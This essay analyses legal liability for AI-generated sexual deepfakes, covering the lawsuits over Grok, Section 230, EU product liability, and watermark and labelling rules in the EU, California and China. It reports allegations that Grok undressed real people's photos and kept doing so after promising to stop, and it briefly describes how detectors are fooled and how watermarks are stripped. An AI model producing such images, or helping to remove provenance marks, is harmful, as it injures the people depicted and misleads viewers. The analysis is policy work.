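Tennessee's approach resembles the EU's intended-purpose test, and Arkansas's resembles the safeguards test. A law about what a tool is designed to do is easy to apply to a site that advertises undressing people, and it doesn't cover developers of general models. But the apps that posed as hairstyle editors would be much harder to prosecute than an open nudify site, because the seller could claim that the tool had an innocent purpose.

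A law about safeguards avoids that problem because it applies whatever the seller claims. But a court then has to decide which safeguards were reasonable, probably after hearing experts from both sides, and an open-weight developer would face much the same uncertainty as in Europe.

Texas protects developers most. Its general AI law prohibits developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful deepfakes, and a developer is not liable just because someone else misused its system. xAI could argue that users chose to undress people in images and that Grok has many other functions. A nudify site might add a background remover and claim that producing deepfakes was not its sole intent.

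Minnesota's trigger is probably the most practical for nudify sites. The state has to prove only that the company offered to undress people, without proving what the developer intended or judging how good its filters were. The trigger also suits general image editors that promote undressing as one feature among many. It is less suited to a chatbot that undresses people only when a user finds a prompt that works.

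All four states have the same difficulty with operators abroad that San Francisco had when it sued nudify sites. Their laws are more likely to change the behaviour of American companies, which are also the most likely to have working filters already.

### The British offence

The UK has chosen criminal law, adding sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to deal with making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", which are tools that make fake intimate pictures. British law had not explicitly forbidden supplying such tools before.

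The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, introduces police guidance on these offences but gives no start date for them. Such guidance usually appears shortly before or after an offence comes into force, so police can probably use the new sections now or soon.

The EU's fines have little effect on an operator with a tiny turnover, but prosecution can still give that person a criminal record. But prosecution requires more evidence. The police have to identify whoever made or supplied the tool, and many nudify operators hide their names and live outside the UK.

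## St. Clair v. xAI: who pays damages

Fines go to the state and prison punishes the offender, but neither compensates the person in the picture, who usually has to sue for damages. The user who asked for the picture is often anonymous or has no money, so victims have begun suing the companies whose models made it. One of the first to sue was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk.

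### The suits against xAI

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered photos of her, including one from her childhood, to show her in a string bikini or in sexual poses, and that the results spread on X. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, she also says that Grok promised to stop when she asked and then made many more, and that X cut off her account's income. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists claims of defective design, manufacturing and marketing, negligence and unjust enrichment, among others. The day before she sued, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made by Grok, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. His statement doesn't contradict her account of the childhood photo, since she describes being shown in a bikini, not naked.

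Eight days later, a woman from South Carolina filed a class action in California on behalf of everyone whom Grok had sexualised without consent. She had posted a clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January, and the next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She says that more than a hundred people saw the altered image in three days and that X refused to remove it (Hendrix, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, 2026). Her eleven claims include product liability, negligence, defamation and violations of privacy. She alleges that xAI tested Grok poorly and gave it written instructions that put no restrictions on adult content. She also alleges that xAI didn't filter sexual material out of the training data (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026).

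Neither the Take It Down Act nor the EU ban covers bikini pictures like hers. Claims for negligence or a defective product don't depend on how those laws define an intimate picture, so a private suit may be her only way to hold the company to account.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| St. Clair | One woman | New York judge sending the case to Texas (July) |
| Adults' class action | Four people, one of them a man | Staying in California (September) |
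| Minors' class action | Five people whom users sexualised in photos taken when they were minors | Stability AI added as a defendant (July) |
| Later class action | A survivor who says xAI trained Grok on its own abusive pictures | Filed in August |

So far xAI has fought mainly over where the cases should be heard. On the day St. Clair sued, it moved her case to a federal court and filed its own suit against her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue there. She calls this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. The New York judge refused her emergency request for an order against further pictures and later agreed to send the case to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July he declined to delay the transfer while she challenged it in a higher court,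 because he thought she was unlikely to succeed.

The judge in the adults' class action decided the other way on 28 September, refusing to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that three of the plaintiffs accepted X's terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had no screenshot of the sign-up screens and couldn't say who had seen which, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In August another judge in the same district had found that Grok's own terms did not bind a user. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* describes this failure as easy to avoid with a better-designed screen. The fourth plaintiff apparently never used X. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her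 as a child, and nobody posted them on X.

xAI has also sued one of its users. It wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims, because its terms of service make users responsible for such costs. In that filing, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes, xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The minors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say the center found 90% of xAI's reports unusable by early 2026, because they lacked the information police need to find a suspect. Both claims could be true, since a company can send many reports and leave the important details out of most of them.

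By early December, no court seems to have decided whether xAI owes any of these people damages.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

To win a design-defect claim under the New York rule that Baldocchi describes, St. Clair must show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would weigh Grok's usefulness against its dangers. In practice, she will probably need to identify a safer design that xAI could have used without ruining the product.

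That should be the easier part of her case. Most rival chatbots refused similar requests, and Grok's pictures showed far fewer barely dressed people after xAI restricted it. Federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but plaintiffs can use it if the defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible. xAI would therefore be unwise to argue that nothing better was possible.

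To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused her harm. St. Clair's complaints to xAI could help her case. Even if the company could not have predicted that users would target her, it could predict further targeting after she reported it.

The injury may be harder to establish. Product liability law developed around physical injuries, and many states limit negligence claims for purely emotional harm. A court could also decide that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. The manufacturing-defect claim looks weakest, because such a defect normally means that one item was made incorrectly, and everybody was using the same Grok.

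The class action's argument about training data is also too strong. The lead plaintiff says that Grok could not have made the pictures if xAI had filtered its training data, but Stable Diffusion 2.x still produced some explicit pictures after Stability AI did so. She could more easily show that a check on requests and finished pictures would have stopped the pictures in her case.

### Whose picture is it?

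Section 230 could defeat these claims even if the plaintiffs can prove all of this. It protects an online service only for "information provided by another information content provider", and defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. xAI therefore has a strong defence if a Grok picture is the user's content, but the defence fails if the picture is xAI's content.

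St. Clair's lawyers argue that material Grok generates "is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. The user supplied a clothed photo and a short instruction, and the model drew everything that made the result sexual. Her lawyers also argue that she is suing over the unsafe design of a product, not over xAI's decision to publish something. This second argument doesn't depend on who created the picture.

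The best argument for xAI is that the user chose the woman, supplied her photo and asked Grok to undress her. On this view, Grok is a tool, like the photo-editing software people used for the same purpose before AI, and the user is the one who knew she had not consented. An AI company might add that a model only "remixes" material from other people. Daily Journal, discussing false statements by chatbots, argues that this defense should fail when the statement never existed in the training data. The same reasoning applies to a fake nude, which didn't exist until the model made it.

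I think the plaintiffs' reading of the text is better. The words "in part" mean that xAI can be a creator even if the user is one too. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the two as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason, and nothing in the definition rules that out. But courts usually ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and this test might protect a company that had a good filter if a skilled user got around it. Miers, the critic of the Take It Down Act, told Reason that liability is hard to justify in such a case, though that hardly describes Grok in early January.

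No court has yet answered the question for a generated picture of a real person, and the closest cases concern other uses of AI. In 2024 a federal court in California held that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Judges in the same district have ruled less favourably for Meta, whose AI tools help advertisers improve their adverts. In March 2026 one found a factual dispute over whether those tools had materially contributed to scam adverts (Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*). If adjusting a customer's advert can make Meta partly its creator, the case for treating a company as a creator should be stronger when its AI draws a whole new picture. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges more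 widely are reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case, before anyone has gathered evidence.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this removes the law's most valuable protection. A small forum may settle a weak claim because it can't afford to keep fighting. But the ruling could help the people suing xAI in California by making it harder for the company to end the case before it has to hand over internal documents. Texas belongs to a different circuit, whose courts don't have to follow the ruling, so xAI's fight over location may affect how easily it can end a case early.

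### Generators, hosts and platforms that only display

A platform that only displays a picture has the strongest defense, because the picture plainly comes from someone else. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to strike down a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. According to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he said the platforms had nothing to do with the videos. The Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove NCII but leaves enforcement to the FTC.

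X mixed the roles of platform and developer awkwardly, because xAI ran the @Grok account that posted the pictures there. X Corp. could therefore argue that the pictures came from "another" provider, xAI. If a court accepted this, X Corp. would be protected but xAI would not, so a plaintiff would do better to sue the generator's owner, as St. Clair did.

A model host such as Civitai resembles the displaying platform if it only stores files that other people made. The nearest precedent concerns EZ Lynk, which ran a kind of app store for software that customises vehicles (reviewed in Goldman, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). The US government said the store helped drivers defeat pollution controls. In 2025 an appeals court let the claim proceed because the government had plausibly alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the software's creators. By the same reasoning, a host whose tools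 let users train a model of a named woman may have less protection than one that only receives the finished file.

Section 230 protects an open-weight developer even less, because the developer made the weights itself. The developer's better defence is that somebody else altered the model, built an app on it and made the picture.

The minors' class action will test that defence. Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in March 2026, and in July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and named Stability AI as a defendant. The plaintiffs say Stability AI knew its models could produce CSAM but dropped its restrictions to win back users, and that others then built nudify apps on the models. Stability AI has never disclosed whether it filtered the data for SDXL, but if the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could get internal records that would show whether it did.

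US law generally doesn't hold the supplier of a non-defective component liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. So the plaintiffs need to show that Stability AI's model was defective, or that the company played a substantial part in building the apps. They also have to connect particular pictures to its models, which is difficult because most nudify apps don't name the model they use. They need that connection even to establish who belongs to the proposed class, which consists of people whose pictures went through apps built on Stability AI's models.

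### Product liability in the EU

EU legislation has settled some questions that American plaintiffs have to argue case by case. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not help anyone harmed by the January version of Grok. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless or to have bought the product.

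The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it does not treat information as one. Its recitals exclude the content of media files, so a victim could claim that the generator was defective but not that the picture was.

Several companies can be liable for the same defective product. If an app builder puts a defective model into its app, the victim can claim against both the builder and the model's developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes its manufacturer. This would probably cover a business that retrains an open model to undress people. The original developer could then argue that its own version had no defect. The owner of a closed model would find this harder to argue, because it is also liable for defects in software and updates that remain under its control.

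Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for defects in it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its other services.

An online marketplace can be liable only if a consumer could buy through it, it gave the impression that it or someone under its control was the supplier, and it failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. This could occasionally apply to an app store, but it would not apply to a social network that merely displays a fake picture.

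A company doesn't owe less because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. That would weaken xAI's argument about "adversarial users", though a victim would still have to prove that Grok lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If Grok violated the new ban on systems that make NCII, that might help her, because courts must presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage she suffered. Courts haven't yet decided whether the ban is such a rule.

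The main limitation is the kind of injury the directive covers.

| Consequence of a deepfake | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Medically recognised depression or anxiety | Yes |
| Therapy and lost wages caused by that illness | Yes |
| Distress or humiliation without a recognised illness | No |
| Loss of privacy or reputation alone | No |
| Money sent to a fraudster with a cloned voice | No |

Most people in the Grok pictures would probably fall into the third and fourth rows. They can still bring claims under other laws, and EU data-protection law allows compensation for distress. But a data-protection claim requires a breach of that law, and privacy and negligence laws differ between countries.

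The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim with a negligence claim must therefore rely on her own country's rules of proof.

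European courts may also treat generated content as the generating company's own. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the court held that the summaries were Google's own content because they made connections found in none of the linked sources. The order was temporary, came from a regional court, and concerned text. The reasoning applies at least as well to images, since an undressed version of a clothed photo also contains something that the source did not.

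### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists who study liability often recommend placing it on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. That party then has a reason to act, and society spends as little as possible on prevention.

Suppose a closed generator makes a million pictures a month and users post them all on one platform. Ten thousand are abusive, and each does $200 of harm. The developer can run a filter that costs ten cents per picture, including the cost of wrongly refusing lawful requests, and stops 80% of the abusive ones. The platform can instead have its staff check 50,000 suspicious pictures before publication at $4 each, which would catch half of the abusive ones.

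| | Developer's filter | Platform's review |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Abusive pictures stopped | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per picture stopped | $12.50 | $40 |
| Harm prevented | $1.6 million | $1 million |

The developer is clearly the cheaper avoider, but if it alone is liable, the platform has no financial reason to review anything. With the filter running, the platform's staff would check about 46,000 pictures and catch 1,000 of the remaining 2,000 abusive ones. That would cost $184 per picture stopped, slightly less than the harm each one does. Placing all the liability on the cheapest avoider can therefore lose a worthwhile second check.

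The answer also changes if the model has open weights. If nine in ten abusive users run a copy without the filter, the filter stops only 800 pictures, at $125 each, and the platform can prevent the harm for less. But the platform can only stop pictures that somebody posts. Review by X could not have protected the plaintiff whose father allegedly never posted his pictures there.

Courts rarely have figures like these, and the harm is the hardest to estimate. The principle still helps explain why the case against xAI is stronger than the case against Stability AI, which could not check requests after it released its weights.

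### When the responsible person can't pay

For most nudify apps, the operator can prevent the harm most easily, by no longer selling the service. But the threat of damages does little to deter an operator whom nobody can identify, or who keeps no money in a country where victims can sue. A teenager who uses the app may also be unable to pay damages.

Suppose a court awards a victim $300,000 and finds the operator 80% responsible and the model's developer 20%. If each pays only its own share and the operator cannot be found, she gets $60,000. Under joint and several liability, which the EU directive requires and some US states apply, she can collect the full $300,000 from the developer. The developer can then try to recover $240,000 from the operator, as xAI is trying to recover its costs from its user, but it will often fail.

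The victim did nothing wrong, so it is fairer for a company that contributed to her injury to bear this risk than for her to. But the developer may pay mostly for someone else's conduct, and an operator that can't be found still has no reason to stop. A large company can insure itself or raise its prices, while a university laboratory might decide not to release its model. The rule is easiest to justify when the developer left out a safeguard that would have prevented or reduced the injury. If the developer took reasonable care, it would be paying for other people's crimes only because those people can't be found.

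Money for damages could also come from suppliers that can identify the operator. A payment company or app store could hold back part of a new image app's revenue as security for claims, so the business with the most control would bear some of the cost.

### Two federal bills

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly produced or distributed them, solicited and received them, or possessed them with intent to distribute. Baldocchi puts the damages at $150,000 to $250,000. The US Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026. The House, which had let an earlier version lapse in 2024, had still not voted on it in February.

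The bill mainly targets users. Someone who asks Grok to make a sexually explicit fake and receives it would fit its description well, even if he never posts it. A nudify operator might also fit, because it knows its product makes these fakes. It would be harder to show that the owner of a general chatbot knowingly produced a particular picture, unless the owner had ignored repeated warnings. The bill also doesn't change Section 230, so a platform that only displays the picture would keep its protection. A victim whose abuser has no money would win a large judgment she couldn't collect.

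The NO FAKES Act, which members of both chambers reintroduced in April 2025, would cover all realistic digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, not only sexual ones. It would make people liable for publishing such copies without permission, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. It would also make companies liable for offering a product or service designed primarily to copy a particular, identified person without permission. That would probably include an add-on model of a named actress. It would not include Grok, and it might not include most nudify apps, because they undress whoever is in the photo.

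To avoid liability, online platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after receiving a valid notice. Under its own terms, the bill would be an intellectual-property law, and Section 230 does not shield platforms from claims under such laws. A platform that only displays a deepfake would therefore face a new risk of paying damages, while the developer of a general image generator would face little such risk.

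## Marking and labelling rules in the EU, California and China

Marking rules are meant to ensure that viewers know when AI made a picture. They leave the picture up, whereas bans, removal duties and lawsuits are meant to stop harmful pictures or hold someone liable for them. The EU, California and China have all adopted marking rules, but they divide the duties differently among the company that generates a picture, the platform that carries it and the person who posts it.

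### How a mark reaches a viewer

A visible label is a logo or a few words on the picture or next to it. Viewers can read it without software, but a user can crop out a logo, and a caption next to the picture isn't included in the downloaded file.

Provenance metadata is a record attached to the file, which might give the name of the AI system and the date. The leading standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The generator's software computes a fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record. But the signature can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, which leaves a picture that looks like any other. Platforms often delete metadata automatically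 to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive the loss of metadata. A crude watermark changes the brightness of chosen pixels by one step out of 256. The change is invisible, but ordinary compression can erase it. More robust methods spread the signal across the whole picture or hide a pattern in the random noise that an image model starts from.

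Detecting a watermark is a matter of probability. Suppose a watermark consists of 64 hidden ones and zeros. An unmarked picture will match about 32 of them by chance, so a company might treat a picture as marked if at least 50 match. About one in 283,000 unmarked pictures would pass that test, so a platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly label about 350 of them. Requiring more matches would reduce these errors, but the platform would then miss more of the marked pictures that users had cropped or compressed.

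Viewers learn of a hidden mark only if the generator adds it and the platform keeps it, or at least reads it before deleting it, and shows a label where people will notice it.

### The EU's duties for providers and deployers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, the companies behind AI generators, and deployers, their professional users. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly disclose that a deepfake comes from AI, with lighter rules for artistic and satirical work. The duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

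The Act doesn't count people who use AI privately as deployers, so a boy who posts a fake picture of a classmate has no duty under Article 50 to label it. Viewers could learn it is fake only if the platform checks for the provider's hidden mark.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet both duties. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. According to another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do, but signing isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the law.

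The Code requires providers to mark most images, audio and video in at least two ways, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The experts concluded that no single technique is good enough for content that people can share online. As far as technically feasible, the marks must withstand common changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Providers must also test them against deliberate attacks.

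Each provider must also offer a free detector. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive detector, but never researchers, journalists, fact-checkers or the police. Providers must delete each submitted picture immediately after checking it. This matters to a victim, who may not want to send a fake nude of herself to another company.

Each watermark usually needs its own detector, so a journalist with a suspicious picture might have to try a dozen. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can route each query to the right detector through a common interface, add a public signpost that shows which detector to use, or share one detector. Some companies have started to use the same watermark. Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others on its own watermark, SynthID, according to *Google is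 signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code, 103 of them for the section on marking. That number is a poor guide to how many pictures the Code covers, because the 103 include an airline and Barcelona's provincial council. Of the ten companies Rijsbosch and colleagues tested that run image generators on their own models, only OpenAI and Google were among the signatories. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI and Adobe were not. They must still obey Article 50 and can show in other ways that they do. Adobe is a leading backer of C2PA, so its absence doesn't suggest that it opposes marking.

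### What the EU leaves to open-weight developers and platforms

Article 50, like the ban in Article 5, applies only to AI systems. Reed Smith explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a complete open-source image generator is an AI system, but weights published by themselves are not. An app builder who adds a user interface to those weights becomes the provider and has to mark the images the app generates.

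The Code's first draft suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues merely encourage developers to build watermarking into the model. Signatories must generally forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for free and open-source releases they need only mention good practice in the documentation.

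A watermark built into a model's weights would be harder to leave out than one that separate code adds afterwards. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, used an open-source library to integrate watermarking into some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find that watermark in the output of many apps that use these companies' models. Anyone can retrain open weights, so a built-in watermark would mainly work on apps whose builders don't bother to remove it. The softer wording therefore probably makes little difference to stopping determined offenders, but more to getting careless businesses to watermark their output.

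The EU's bigger omission concerns platforms. According to the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer, even if it labels that content. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Labelling deepfakes is one way for the largest platforms to meet their duty under the DSA to reduce risks, but the Commission would have to build a case against a particular platform to make it label them. A company that provides an image generator can therefore comply fully with the EU's rules without any viewer learning that the generator's images are synthetic.

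### California's duties for platforms, hosts and camera makers

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* originally covered only companies that make AI generators. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for three other kinds of company, according to the act's text and law firms' summaries.

The developer of a generator with more than 1 million monthly visitors must put a hidden mark in its output, let users add a visible label, and provide a detection tool. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must check what they distribute for provenance data, show users when it is present, and let them inspect it, according to LexBlog. Platforms also must not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

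This fills the gap in the EU's rules, though only for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a company's private watermark probably won't. If someone deletes the metadata before uploading a picture, the platform may therefore have no duty to look further.

From January 2027, a site that offers source code or model weights for download must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). Weights alone usually add no marks, so a strict reading of this rule could cover much of what Hugging Face and Civitai distribute. A lenient reading would cover only complete programs that generate pictures without marking them. It is also unclear whether a LoRA trained to depict a particular actress would count as a system. Because the rule applies only to hosts that act knowingly, they have some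 protection, but also a reason not to test what they host.

From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices sold in California must let users put a hidden mark in what they record. Unlike marks on synthetic media, this one helps people show that a recording is genuine. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), noted that recordings can be powerful evidence of the truth. As fakes become convincing, a politician can dismiss a real recording as AI, and marking synthetic pictures doesn't help anyone prove him wrong. But data about the device could also help someone identify a photographer who needs to stay anonymous, so people need to be able to turn the mark off.

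California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, and the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue (TechInformed). If a court found one violation a day, a year of violations would cost about $1.8 million. That could worry a small company, but it is far less than the EU's maximum fine, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

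These duties may change before they take effect. SB 1000, a bill pending in summer 2026, would rewrite parts of the Act, including the threshold for generators.

### China's checks by platforms and app stores

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard that specifies details such as the size of visible labels. Providers must add both a visible label and hidden metadata, which is more than the EU's or California's rules require. They may leave out the visible label if a user asks them to and accepts responsibility for labelling.

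People who post synthetic content must declare it. Platforms have to check each file for a hidden label, but a missing label doesn't end their duty. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes how the platform then has to classify the content:

- **Confirmed:** the platform finds the hidden label.
- **Possible:** it finds no hidden label, but the uploader declares that AI made the content.
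- **Suspected:** it has neither, but it finds a visible label or other signs of AI.

The platform shows a matching notice and adds its own metadata, which could help the next platform recognise the file. In principle, this catches pictures from generators that ignore the rules, but the "suspected" group depends on software that guesses from a picture's appearance. Bontcheva and colleagues judged such software too immature for the EU's requirements. Platforms could easily label a genuine photograph as a suspected fake, which is a serious risk in a country where the government also controls what people may publish.

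In China, before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it generates content and check how it labels the results, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). A similar check in Apple's or Google's store would have warned an honest developer but would not have caught the apps disguised as hairstyle editors.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that AI companies such as DeepSeek and platforms including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced labels or detection tools. Large companies therefore responded, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of how much synthetic content is labelled in China.

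| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark by the generator | Required | Required above 1 million monthly visitors | Required |
| Visible label | Professional users must label deepfakes | Generator must offer one | Generator must add one, unless a user takes responsibility |
| Content platform | No direct duty to label | Must read, keep and show standard provenance data from 2027 | Must check files and label even suspected AI content |
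| Sites that distribute models or apps | No specific duty | Model hosts must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark, from 2027 | App stores must check labelling |
| Camera makers | No duty | Must offer a hidden mark from 2028 | No duty |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Depends on other laws |

### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before any of the EU or California duties applied. They chose ten companies with their own models, 30 apps and websites from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten popular models or tools on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one that was clearly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they examined the files and read the companies' documentation and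 any public code.

The study found a hidden mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to lose, and eight used a watermark. Only four systems (8%) always put a visible label on deepfakes. Five more did so only if the user chose it or had not paid for a subscription, so some companies were in effect selling the removal of the label.

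The results depended heavily on who ran the system. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. The researchers detected no marks in pictures from the five models they ran through Hugging Face's own interface, three of which were versions of Stable Diffusion. Even when a company marked pictures in its own app, other apps that rented the same model didn't necessarily do so, just as Grok's safeguards didn't carry over to the Tokyo developer's app.

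The 38% may be too low, because the researchers could find a watermark only if its detector was public. Meta, for example, described an invisible watermark but did not release the detector. The figure also counts every system equally, although ChatGPT makes far more images than an obscure phone app. The survey is a useful baseline from early 2025, and repeating it now that the EU's grace period has ended would show what the law has changed.

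### What platforms do with marked uploads

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. Indicator found that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label images from their own generators.

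The Washington Post ran a simpler test the same month for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). It made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video can't show how often a platform fails, but the test does show that reading a mark and keeping it are separate tasks. YouTube apparently recognised the video, but anyone who downloaded it there and posted it elsewhere would have shared a file without credentials.

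In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the first audit, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains that much of the remaining failure came from companies using different formats. IPTC is a news-industry body that maintains an older metadata standard. OpenAI and Google both put their marks in C2PA records but used different versions of the standard, while Meta used IPTC's simpler format.

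| | OpenAI's pictures | Google's pictures | Meta's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Missed |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Missed | Recognised |
| Instagram | Apparently missed | Apparently missed | Some recognised |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed the pictures from one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. This is encouraging in one way, because the problem is easy to fix without new research. Generators could write both formats, as IPTC recommends, and platforms could read both. But someone has to insist that they do, and the EU's rules don't assign that job to anyone in particular.

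Google, Meta and OpenAI are also easy cases because all three have promised to mark their output. The audits don't show what happens to pictures from a small app that adds no mark, but a platform can only guess whether an unmarked picture is AI-generated.

### How many of 100 images get a label

Suppose 60 of 100 AI-generated images have a mark, 70% of the marks survive the upload in a readable form, and the platform labels half of the images whose marks it can read. Viewers then see labels on 21 of the 100:

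100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21

The number would rise to 35 if every generator added a mark and nothing else changed, and to 60 if platforms read and labelled every mark but generators did nothing new.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks in 38% of systems, and platforms labelled 33% of the posts in Indicator's first audit. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate for 2025 of 12 or 13 labelled images out of 100. The estimate needs no separate adjustment for marks lost during upload, because the 33% already accounts for them.

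The true number was probably higher for ordinary images, because the most popular generators are more likely to add marks. It was probably lower for harmful images, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds none. The estimate still shows the limits of the EU's approach, because platforms that behaved as they did in 2025 would label only about 33 images in 100 even if every provider obeyed Article 50(2). California's and China's rules cover both providers and platforms, so they could achieve more if they are enforced.

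### Marks that someone tries to remove

The calculation leaves out deliberate interference with the marks. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. This was before the grace period ended, and companies may have improved their detectors since. The Washington Post had already found online services offering to remove Sora's visible logo.

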